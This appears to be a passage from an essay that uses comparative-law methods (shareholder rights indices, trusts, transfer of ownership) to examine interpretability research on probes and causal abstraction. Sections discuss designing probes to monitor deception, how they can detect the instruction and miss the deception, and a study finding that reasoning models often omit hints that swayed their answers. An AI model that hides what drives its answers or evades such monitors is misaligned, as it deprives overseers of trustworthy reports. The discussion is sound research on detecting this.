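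Kötz thinks that English and German courts sometimes decide similar cases differently, but he offers his examples as "hunches" because there is little research. In one, a tenant had the right to end a lease on 13 January but gave notice for 12 January by an obvious mistake. Kötz says a German court would have readily accepted the notice. In England, the Court of Appeal unanimously rejected it, and the House of Lords then accepted it by three votes to two. A table of final results would show that the two countries agreed, but not how close they came to disagreeing. In another example, the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to negotiate in good faith, whereas German law can impose liability for careless or disloyal negotiation even without such an agreement.

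Michaels has two objections to calling this factual method functional. When courts in two systems reach the same result, the method does not show whether the similarity is accidental or how the result relates to the needs of society. And because the questions are about cases, the problems are always disputes and the solutions court decisions. New Zealand's accident insurance pays victims without a lawsuit, so a questionnaire about court rulings could easily overlook it. The third level of the Trento questionnaire, on social and economic factors, answers part of this criticism, as does Mattei and Bussani's warning against focusing too much on case law. But contributors still begin with a dispute, so there will seem to be less to report about a society that prevents the dispute or settles it out of court.

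### The checklist of shareholder rights

Detailed case studies are slow and do not produce numbers that an economist can put into a regression. In 1998 Rafael La Porta and three fellow economists tried a faster approach. Their index scored 49 countries, giving one point for each of six rules that protect shareholders. The rules let shareholders vote by post, keep the right to sell their shares before a meeting, elect directors to represent a minority, seek remedies for oppressed minorities, buy newly issued shares first, and call a special meeting with a tenth of the shares or less.

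Common-law countries scored higher on average than civil-law countries. Countries with high scores also tended to have larger stock markets and more widely spread ownership of companies. Over 100 published papers later used the index.

In *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, Spamann (2008) collected the legal data again for 46 of the countries. La Porta and colleagues had relied mainly on secondary sources, such as an accounting firm's guides to doing business abroad, and had not involved lawyers. Spamann sent questionnaires to local lawyers, checked their answers against the legal materials, and wrote a 15-page protocol for scoring the answers. The scores of 33 countries changed, and the correlation between the old and new values was only 0.53. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

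Many of the original scores were defensible individually but inconsistent with each other. Austria and Germany have almost identical provisions on the right to buy new shares, yet only Austria received the point. Finland and the United States both let companies adopt proportional board representation for minority shareholders, and neither makes it the default, yet only the United States received the point. The definitions did not specify whether a rule had to be compulsory, apply by default or only be available.

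Another error came from mixing formants. The index was meant to measure the law, but its scores here reflected what companies did. German companies commonly required shareholders to deposit their shares before a meeting and American companies did not, so Germany lost a point and the United States gained one. Yet the law in both countries allowed companies to require the deposit and did not require it by default.

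With the corrected values, the advantage of the common-law countries disappeared. Countries in the German legal family had the highest average, followed by the Scandinavian countries. The French family still had the lowest, but its difference from the common-law average was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). When Spamann read the definitions more generously, so that the United States kept its 5, the common-law and civil-law averages were still nearly equal, at 4.38 and 4.37. *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (Spamann 2010), the journal version, reports the same number of corrections and the same correlation.

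An earlier check by other researchers had found far fewer mistakes. They showed local experts the original definitions and scores and asked for the current answer, and the experts pointed out only eight errors. Spamann attributes this to the experts reading the vague definitions in whatever way fitted the scores they were shown. Researchers run the same risk when they show people a feature's existing label and ask whether it seems right.

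The common-law advantage reappeared in 2008, when a group that included three of the four original economists published a revised index. It adopted most of Spamann's corrections but also redefined some of the six rules. Spamann objects that the new definitions again made scores depend partly on the words a law uses. A country now lost its point on the deposit of shares only if its law explicitly allowed the requirement. A country whose law allowed it implicitly, by leaving companies free to write their own rules, kept the point. The item on oppressed minorities now asked whether shareholders could challenge decisions that were "unfair, prejudicial, oppressive, or abusive". These terms come from English company law, and even English lawyers have interpreted them in very different ways.

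Armour, Deakin and colleagues (2009), in *Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development*, described rules by their function rather than in terms specific to one country, and tracked changes in the law over time. They also found stronger protection in common-law systems, though civil-law systems were catching up. They attributed the gap to the emerging global standard, which drew mainly on Anglo-American practice and so gave common-law countries a head start. They found no long-run effect of stronger protection on stock markets. Spamann had therefore shown that the original evidence was unsound, but not that the two legal families protect shareholders equally well.

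Michaels argues in *The Functionalism of Legal Origins* that this kind of research takes too little account of functional equivalents, a problem that accurate coding would not fix. A country gets no credit for protecting shareholders by means outside the six rules. Any ranking also applies only to the function the index measures, but readers can easily mistake it for a ranking of whole legal systems.

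### Test inputs for a network

For a network, the nearest equivalent of Schlesinger's cases is a set of test inputs. Researchers often write them as *contrast pairs*, two inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Spain". They run both through the model, subtract one activation from the other, and average over *n* pairs to get a direction:

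*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

Here *h*ᵢ⁺ is the activation for the true statement in pair *i* and *h*ᵢ⁻ is the activation for the false one. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two inputs share, but it doesn't remove things that regularly accompany the concept. "Lyon" and "France" occur together far more often than "Lyon" and "Spain", so the direction may reflect familiarity as well as truth. Schlesinger's rule about relevant facts suggests fixing this by listing everything that might affect the model's response and varying each item separately from the concept.

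Pairing inputs can also fail to remove a distraction that both contain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each of their film reviews. They then made two copies of each review, one ending with a claim that it was positive and the other with a claim that it was negative. A method for finding structure in such pairs without labels grouped the reviews by the added word, not by whether they were favourable.

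A high probe score can also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were studying whether networks represent grammatical categories, such as noun and verb. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. No network could have learned these labels in training, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which label. They called the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

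selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a flexible probe identifies grammatical categories with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 93%, while a linear probe scores 96% and 70%. The flexible probe is slightly more accurate on the grammatical categories, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. The linear probe's score is therefore better evidence that the categories were already present in the network.

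Random labels are less useful when every input is a different sentence. However flexible the probe is, it will score about 50% on new sentences because it cannot have memorised their labels. The control works only if the random labels are assigned to something that recurs, such as a topic or a sentence pattern. Researchers now also use stronger baselines than random guessing, as Garg did for Othello.

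### Topic and template

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. It does not show whether the probe has learned the intended concept or something that always appears with it. In tests for deception, that something is most likely the way researchers wrote the examples.

Suppose researchers want a probe for deception. They write conversations in which a model sells a used car. In half of them, the instructions tell the model to hide a defect, and it does. In the other half, the instructions don't tell it to, and the model mentions the defect. The researchers train a probe on these conversations and test it on similar ones about selling houses, boats and medical devices. It separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 for every topic.

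This would show that the probe does not depend on cars. But every topic uses the same template, so the probe might be detecting the order to hide something and not the deception. Adding more topics would not help. The researchers need conversations in which the order and the deception come apart:

| Instructions | What the model does | Score if the probe detects deception | Score if the probe detects the order |
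|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the defect | Denies it | High | High |
| Hide the defect | Reveals it anyway | Low | High |
| No order to hide | Denies a defect it knows about | High | Low |
| No order to hide | Reveals it | Low | Low |

The original test contained only the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same scores. The third row is the hardest to fill, because the researchers need separate evidence that the model knew about the defect and was not mistaken. It is also the most important, because a probe used to monitor a model has to catch deception that the model was not instructed to commit.

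### Lists of concepts

Some methods start from the network and ask which concept best describes each of its units. The answer then depends on which concepts are available. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched units in image-recognition networks to a fixed list of more than a thousand visual concepts. For each unit, they compared the region of an image where it was most active, *A*, with the region that people had labelled with a concept, *C*. They scored the match by the overlap:

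overlap = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|

The unit received the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score passed a threshold. If a unit responded to shiny curved surfaces and the list had no entry for them, it might get the label "car" or no label.

A longer list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, just as adding a seventh rule to the shareholder index would not cover every way of protecting shareholders. Reporting the runner-up as well as the winning label would help, because nearly equal scores suggest that neither label is quite right. Repeating the analysis with a different list would also help. If a unit's label changes from "car" to "bathtub" when "car" is removed, both labels were probably approximations. A language model can write descriptions without a list, but it still works from a limited set of example inputs, and its descriptions can miss the point, as those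 that O'Reilly and colleagues found for "Author" did.

### A model's explanation, its activations and its answers

Researchers can also ask a model how it reached an answer. This adds another kind of evidence, which may conflict with the others in the way that legal formants do. The three levels of the Trento questionnaire have rough counterparts in a network:

| Level | In law | In a language model |
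|---|---|---|
| Operative rules | The result that courts reach | The model's output |
| Descriptive formants | The reasons that lawyers give | The model's explanation of its output |
| Metalegal formants | Policy, economic conditions, the organisation of courts | Training data, training objective, developers' instructions |

Activations are missing from this table because law has no equivalent. Nobody can directly observe how a judge reached a decision, so comparatists must infer what mattered from the pattern of results. Researchers can compare a network's stated reasons with its computation.

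*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That method also gives 95, but it isn't the one the researchers had traced. There is the same mismatch between stated and actual reasoning when a German judgment cites section 242 but rests on a more specific rule.

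Behaviour alone can reveal a similar gap. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggested that the hint had influenced it, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Like Schlesinger's technique for finding factors that courts respond to without acknowledging them, this method involves changing one fact, keeping the rest of the case the same and seeing whether the result changes.

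Self-descriptions still have some value as evidence. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Its reports therefore had some connection with its activations, but a researcher who relied on them alone would have missed most of the added concepts. All these models are more than a year old and the rates may be quite different in newer ones, so each model needs its own comparison. When the sources disagree, the Trento practice is to record each answer separately. A researcher who did the same would record the model's explanation, the probe's reading and the output individually instead of combining them into a single score.

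## Testing whether a candidate does the same work

Once researchers have a written function and a candidate for it, such as a direction that separates true statements from false ones, they still have to show that the two belong together. The claim that a network "has" a concept can mean three different things:

- *Same information*: a probe can read the concept from the network's activations.
- *Same result*: the network gives the outputs that it would give if it used the concept.
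- *Same function*: the network arrives at those outputs by using the candidate as the specification describes.

Finding information in a candidate does not show that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Similarly, the number on a court file may show what kind of dispute it concerns, although no judge decides the case by the number. Two systems can also work differently and still agree in their results, although such agreement seems to be better evidence and comparative lawyers rely on it heavily.

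### Transfer of ownership

Suppose Anna sells her piano to Ben, who pays for it but leaves it at her house for a week. In French law, the piano normally becomes Ben's when the two agree on the sale. German law normally requires Anna to hand it over as well, though they can agree on a substitute, such as Anna keeping it on Ben's behalf. Judging by their stated rules, the two systems differ on a basic point of property law.

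Michaels notes that systems of these two kinds nevertheless give remarkably similar answers in specific cases, and summarises the answers in three rules:

1. Between seller and buyer, ownership passes by agreement alone.
2. As far as other people are concerned, it passes when the buyer takes possession.
3. Other people who know about the agreement must accept that ownership has passed under the first rule.

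Under these rules, Ben can insist on having the piano if Anna changes her mind. If Anna sells it again to Clara, who takes it home without knowing about Ben, Clara keeps it. If Clara did know, she has to give it up.

Michaels thinks the three rules describe the legal systems better than the systems' own rules do, but that it is a mistake to treat them as more real than those rules. A French judge starts from the agreement and a German judge from the handover, and each needs further rules and exceptions to reach the result. The three rules can predict the decision without describing how the judge reached it.

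Networks can also reach the same results in different ways. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines networks that answer questions about images of handwritten digits, where the ink colour reveals what the digits show. Every network was at least 97.6% accurate on ordinary images, and those that relied entirely on colour scored 100%. An explanation that assumed these colour-based networks used the digits themselves would have predicted their answers on ordinary images almost perfectly, but it mispredicted the results of 52% of the simple interventions on them. The paper also proves that more images of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, because the competing explanations agree on all of them.

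### From problems to institutions and back

In the notation that Michaels borrows from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, the problem *a* is now whose claim to the goods prevails. Under French law, *α*₁, the solution is transfer by agreement, *β*₁, and under German law, *α*₂, it is transfer by delivery, *β*₂. Cassirer wanted a general rule that would generate such combinations, just as 2*n* generates the whole series 2, 4, 6 and so on, including members that nobody has written down yet. He wrote this rule as *a x y*, where *x* stands for any of the *α*s and *y* for any of the *β*s.

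For law, this would mean that a comparatist who knew enough about a third legal system, *α*₃, could work out which institution, *β*₃, to expect there. Differences between institutions would then follow from differences between legal systems. Michaels calls the formal version promising but questions whether societies are as regular as mathematics.

In practice, the argument for functional equivalence usually works backwards from the results:

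1. Courts in two legal systems decide similar cases alike.
2. Their institutions are therefore probably responses to the same problem.
3. The comparatist works out what the problem is from what the institutions do.
4. Since both institutions respond to this problem, they are functionally equivalent.

The conclusion can hardly turn out false, because the comparatist has described the problem to fit the institutions. Michaels compares this circularity to the *hermeneutic circle* in the theory of interpretation, where a reader uses the whole text to understand each sentence and the sentences to understand the whole, and keeps adjusting both. A comparatist who is interpreting has to make the link between problem and institution plausible but doesn't have to prove it. Michaels concedes that this "would be problematic for a positive science".

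Interpretability research is much closer to a science of that kind. Suppose a researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature, decides that the feature detects lies, and then presents the same inputs as evidence. This argument is circular in the same way. An empirical science can use circular reasoning to form hypotheses, but each hypothesis must then predict something the researcher did not use to form it. Cassirer's rule would pass this test if it correctly predicted the institution in a third legal system. For a network, the researcher can predict the effect of an intervention.

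Researchers have a great advantage over comparative lawyers because they can rerun a network with a single change. Nobody can retry the dispute over Anna's piano in a Germany that differs only in its delivery rule, and a real reform of the rule would come with many other changes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which researchers can observe and manipulate every part. The difficulty is describing the results at a level people can understand.

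### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal abstraction* is a formal theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the workings of a more complicated system. It requires an algorithm with named variables and a translation between the states of the network and the values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network always has the effect that the algorithm predicts. For every input *b* and every intervention *i* that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

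τ(*N*ᵢ(*b*)) = *A*_ω(*i*)(*b*)

Here *N*ᵢ(*b*) is the state of the network after the intervention, τ translates this state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. De Blanc's test for matching two models of the world had a similar form, with an agent's actions in place of interventions.

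A stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, gives each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without some such requirement, agreement under interventions does not show where each variable is in the network.

Researchers usually test an abstraction with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, the *source*, and record the activation at the candidate location. They then run it on another input, the *base*, and overwrite the activation at that location with the recorded one. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree:

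IIA = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*N*(*b*, swap from *s*) = *A*(*b*, swap from *s*)]

The sum runs over all pairs of base *b* and source *s* in the test set *D*, and the bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. A person might compute *x* + *y* first and then add *z*. Suppose a researcher thinks one location in the network holds the partial sum *x* + *y*. The base input (1, 2, 3) normally gives 6. The source input (4, 5, 6) has a partial sum of 9, so if the researcher is right, copying the activation at that location from the source run into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12.

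An output of 12 would not settle the matter, however. Each number in this source is exactly 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so the output would also be 12 if the location held *y* + *z*. The researcher needs more varied pairs, as in these invented results:

| Base | Source | Prediction if the location holds *x* + *y* | Prediction if it holds *y* + *z* | Network's output after the swap |
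|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 7, 9) | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| (5, 0, 2) | (3, 3, 8) | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| (2, 6, 1) | (9, 8, 4) | 18 | 14 | 17 |

The IIA is 0.75 for *x* + *y* and 0.25 for *y* + *z*. Without the swaps, both algorithms always give the correct total, so testing them on ordinary addition could not have distinguished them.

An average of 0.75 does not show whether the failures have anything in common, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for groups of inputs within which every swap succeeds. IIA also compares only the final outputs and does not test how the algorithm's variables depend on each other, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes.

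### A real network that adds three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They first trained it further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes.

Overwriting an entire activation would have been too crude, because one activation carries many kinds of information across the same neurons. Pîslar and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a small part of activation space that carries the variable and swaps only that part:

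*h*′ = *h*_b + *R*ᵀ(*R* *h*_s − *R* *h*_b)

In this formula, *h*_b and *h*_s are the activations for the base and the source, and the rows of the matrix *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's. The search adjusts *R* to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and Pîslar and colleagues could locate each one. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was only partly accurate. The most accurate was *x* + *y*, probably because the model processes its input from left to right and has no access to *z* when it processes *y*.

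One hypothesis, which Pîslar and colleagues call trivial, had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer, including those where the network had not added anything yet. Its only internal variable was the total of all three numbers, so a swap should make the network give the source's answer. Copying enough information about the source achieves that whether or not the network has computed the total. A high IIA is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis includes a substantial claim about the steps before the answer.

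### The non-linear representation dilemma

An *alignment map* translates a network's activations into coordinates that correspond to an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which in effect rotates activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map. They proved that some map will then perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

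1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room to give every variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
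5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks but acknowledge exceptions. They also prove that, if the computer's rounding is ignored, the second assumption almost always holds for randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

The proof works because the map can compute the algorithm itself. An activation that identifies the input contains everything needed to calculate *x* + *y*, even if the network never calculates it. The map can perform the addition, write the result into one coordinate and keep the remaining information in the spare ones. After a swap, it can map the altered coordinates back to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires, because the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The non-linear probes for Othello raised a milder form of this problem,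 since they could calculate a disc's colour from information about its owner. Similarly, a lawyer could "translate" any legal code into any other with a long enough table of exceptions, but most of the law would be in the table.

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. Their first task was *hierarchical equality*. The network receives two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the network has to classify whether this relation is the same for both pairs. One algorithm for this task checks each pair separately and then compares the two results.

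With linear maps, this algorithm matched a trained three-layer network well in the early layers and much less well in the third. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern, which appears to show where the network stores the two findings. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

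They found something similar with two logically equivalent algorithms. For three conditions *A*, *B* and *C*, one computes (*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*), while the other computes *B* and (*A* or *C*). The two always give the same result, like two legal doctrines that decide every case alike. Linear maps gave higher scores for the second algorithm, especially in later layers. Non-linear maps gave almost perfect scores for both.

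For language models, Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Maria and Tom found a key. Tom gave it to", which the model should complete with "Maria". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. They tested the Pythia language models, which have published snapshots from different stages of training. Only the two larger models they tested ever learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task at all, so the experiment found perfect IIA even where the theorem's fifth assumption is violated.

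The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the random starting weights to the end of training. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient, first those with one or two layers and eventually a linear map, which came close to a perfect score. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, so the weakest map showed when the model learned the task, while the most powerful one did not.

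Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in another form, while those who allow any map learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

### Replies to the dilemma

The simplest response is to restrict the map. Linear maps have some justification, because later layers can easily use information in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, but they knew of no non-linear variable with a demonstrated causal role in a pretrained large language model. This supports starting with linear maps, but it is weak evidence that they suffice, since most researchers look only for linear representations.

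Linear maps can also make a candidate look like a better match than it is. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA for linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further restrictions: giving each variable separate parts of the network, penalising maps that leave out parts with a causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it.

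Alternatively, researchers can allow complex maps but count their complexity against them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide whether a linear map with an IIA of 90% is better evidence than an eight-layer map with 100%. An earlier debate over how powerful a probe should be, which produced Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, never settled the equivalent question. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear map's similarity to the model's own progress favours a linear representation, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

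A comparison with an untrained network is more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard statistical methods found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

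Garg's measure for Othello is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline, and the untrained network's IIA could serve as that baseline. In the sentence task, the untrained network's IIA is already 100% with the eight-layer map. No trained network can improve on that, so the test cannot provide evidence that training created the match.

Sutter and colleagues made the test harder by using different names to train and evaluate the maps. Even complex maps now failed on the random network, while the non-linear map still scored perfectly on the trained network and the linear map did reasonably well there. The earlier perfect score on random weights had therefore probably depended on seeing the same names again. This is the study's best evidence that causal abstraction can distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that has not. But a higher score on the trained network does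 not prove that the algorithm is the right one, because a trained network that solved the task in another way might also score higher than an untrained one. Researchers should run the same comparison on rival algorithms.

### The philosophical defence

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They relate it to an older debate, in which the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it holds even though the alignment map preserves causal relations.

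They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. Even if the class has no limits, they argue, anyone who has a successful map can, in principle, use it to make the network behave as the algorithm predicts. They are willing to call this implementation in a minimal sense. But it may explain very little, because people usually want to understand more than the behaviour they have already recorded, including what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

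Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child is judging whether each pair is the same, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up and down. If it does not, the child was using something narrower than sameness. Similarly, a map that relies on patterns the network does not itself use gives no reason to expect success with new objects. The test with new names applies this idea to language models, although Sutter and colleagues did not design it in response to the philosophers.

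The defence is weaker where Geiger, Harding and Icard stress how hard it was for Sutter and colleagues to learn the contrived maps. The maps were hard to learn for one hierarchical equality algorithm, which stored the whole first object and never scored much above 50%. But the maps for random language models reached 100%, so the difficulty of learning a map does not reliably rule out false matches.

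The defence adds a condition that IIA does not measure. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, an internal state represents a property in a given task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can *misrepresent* the property. Suppose a network treats two different faces as the same and gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with an exception for these two faces would fit the network better than one that only checks for sameness. But under that algorithm, the network's answer would be correct. To say that the network misjudged the faces, a researcher must prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse.

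For a concept such as truth, a matching category should be wrong whenever the model is wrong about whether a statement is true. If researchers keep adjusting the description of the category until it fits every activation, they will end up with "whatever the model treats as true", a category the model can never get wrong. A better match may therefore have slightly imperfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), provided that the failures look like errors and researchers specified in advance what would count as an error.

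### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could, for example, check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

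Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could do the task without the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits and, on average, about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the steps of each. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it carried out the steps.

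Méloux and colleagues tested many small networks, and fewer than 2% had exactly one such mapping. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search a large language model this way, and they acknowledge that the problem might be different there.

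Méloux and colleagues doubt that the obvious remedy, choosing the simplest explanation, is enough. In their experiments, this criterion still left more than one explanation. They also question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more neuron.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The paper also recounts a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics showed that a swap can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, which gives a false picture of how the network usually operates. Defenders answered that the method still predicts and controls the output. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

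How much it matters that a mapping is unique depends on its intended use. A researcher who only wants to change a network's answers on familiar inputs can use any mapping that does so reliably. A deception monitor also has to work on unfamiliar inputs, where two mappings that agreed on every test may give different readings. It would be sensible to keep several successful mappings and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

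New kinds of cases can also distinguish between explanations that fit familiar cases equally well. If Anna agrees to sell Ben her piano but goes bankrupt before delivering it, the piano goes to Ben under a pure agreement rule and to her creditors under a pure delivery rule.

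## Recording matches that are partial or one-to-many

A candidate can pass a strict test for one function and still lack others that its counterpart has. Kronke, in *The “Functional Approach” in Comparative Law, Private International Law*, recalls that the labour lawyer Folke Schmidt found five functions of collective labour agreements. The agreements keep the peace, let employees control the supply of labour, set standard conditions, organise cooperation between the two sides and act as a code for the industry. American unions and employers do not expect their agreements to create cooperation. A comparatist who matched American and European agreements by name and form would miss this difference.

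One country may also use several institutions to do what a single institution does elsewhere. A buyer of land needs to know that the seller owns it. In Germany, the buyer can rely on a public land register. In a country without one, a lawyer may trace earlier deeds while an insurance company covers the risk that the lawyer has missed something. Kronke describes a study that compared the register with both the lawyer's search and the insurance. Matching the register to the search alone would make the foreign system look less protective than it is.

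### The trust and its civil-law counterparts

Michaels lists the English trust among the classic subjects of functional comparison. In a trust, a trustee owns assets but must manage them for someone else's benefit or for a purpose such as charity. If the trustee goes bankrupt, their personal creditors cannot take the assets.

German law traditionally has no single institution that does all this. It divides the work among several:

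| What the English trust does | German counterpart | A difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Looks after property left to a young child | An executor who administers the inheritance | The administration normally ends after 30 years at most |
| Gives a widow the income for life and the children the capital later | Prior and subsequent heirs | The widow owns the property herself, within limits, and needs no trustee |
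| Supports a charity | A foundation | The foundation is a legal person and owns the assets itself |
| Holds shares for an investor | A fiduciary contract (*Treuhand*) | If the holder sells the shares in breach of the contract, a buyer who knew of the breach can usually keep them |

Each row is a sound match for its own function, but no German institution matches the trust as a whole. The last column is as important as the middle one. An English investor could normally recover the shares from a buyer who knew of the breach, and a lawyer who recorded only "trust = *Treuhand*" would wrongly tell a German investor to expect the same.

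The Hague Trusts Convention of 1985 was meant to let countries without the trust recognise foreign ones, so its drafters defined the trust by its features. In a trust, someone places assets under the control of a trustee for a beneficiary or a specified purpose. The assets form a separate fund, the title is in the name of the trustee or someone acting for the trustee, and the trustee must manage the assets and account for them.

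This definition helps a judge in Milan recognise an English trust, but it would be a poor guide for finding functional equivalents. A German foundation can do the same charitable work, but it doesn't meet the definition because no trustee holds its assets. The definition may also be too broad. The Italian lawyer Maurizio Lupoi criticised it as "shapeless", since many ordinary arrangements put assets under another person's control.

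Even recognition under the Convention is partial. A country that recognises a trust must keep the trust's assets out of reach of the trustee's personal creditors. But it can apply its own mandatory rules, such as those that reserve part of an inheritance for close relatives. It can also refuse to recognise a trust whose significant elements are more closely tied to countries that do not have trusts. The choice of law, the place of administration and the trustee's residence do not count as significant elements for this test.

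### Characterisation and the mahr

Courts sometimes have to choose a single counterpart for a foreign institution, even when the fit is poor. In a cross-border dispute, the category the court chooses, such as contract, maintenance or matrimonial property, determines which country's law applies. If the dispute is between spouses, the applicable law may depend on their nationality when they married under one category, and on where they live now under another. Lawyers call this choice of category *characterisation*, and helping courts make it was one of Rabel's original aims.

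Until the 1950s, according to Kronke, virtually all courts classified a foreign institution as the judge's own law would. Rabel urged them to abandon national concepts altogether and form their categories by comparing legal systems. From the mid-1960s, some courts began to characterise foreign institutions by their purpose and intended effects instead of their form, though they did not go as far as Rabel wanted.

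The *mahr* is hard to place by either method. It is money or other property that a husband promises his wife under Islamic law when they marry, often payable only on divorce or death. Hook's *Enforcement of a promise to pay a mahr* describes several functions. A mahr can support a wife after divorce if she has little claim to maintenance or to a share of the couple's property. It can also be given in exchange for the husband's right to divorce her unilaterally. A wife who wants to end the marriage can offer to give up part of it in return for her husband's consent. Several Western institutions share some of these functions, but none has them all.

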